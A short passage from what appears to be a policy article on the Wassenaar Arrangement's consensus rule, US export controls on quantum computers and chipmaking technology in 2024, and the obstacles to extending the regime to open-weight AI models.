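Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Wassenaar Arrangement's need for consensus has made new export controls much harder to agree. Several members have responded by adopting similar controls outside the group. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of quantum computers and some chipmaking technology, but waived the licence for countries that had adopted equivalent controls. The waiver rewarded countries for matching US controls without requiring them to negotiate a treaty. However, the countries involved were mostly American allies, with similar interests and little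 reason to suspect one another.

The Wassenaar Arrangement would have to change one of its basic rules to cover open weights. Its lists exclude software and technology that are already in the public domain, much as American export law does. Any member, including Russia, could block the change.
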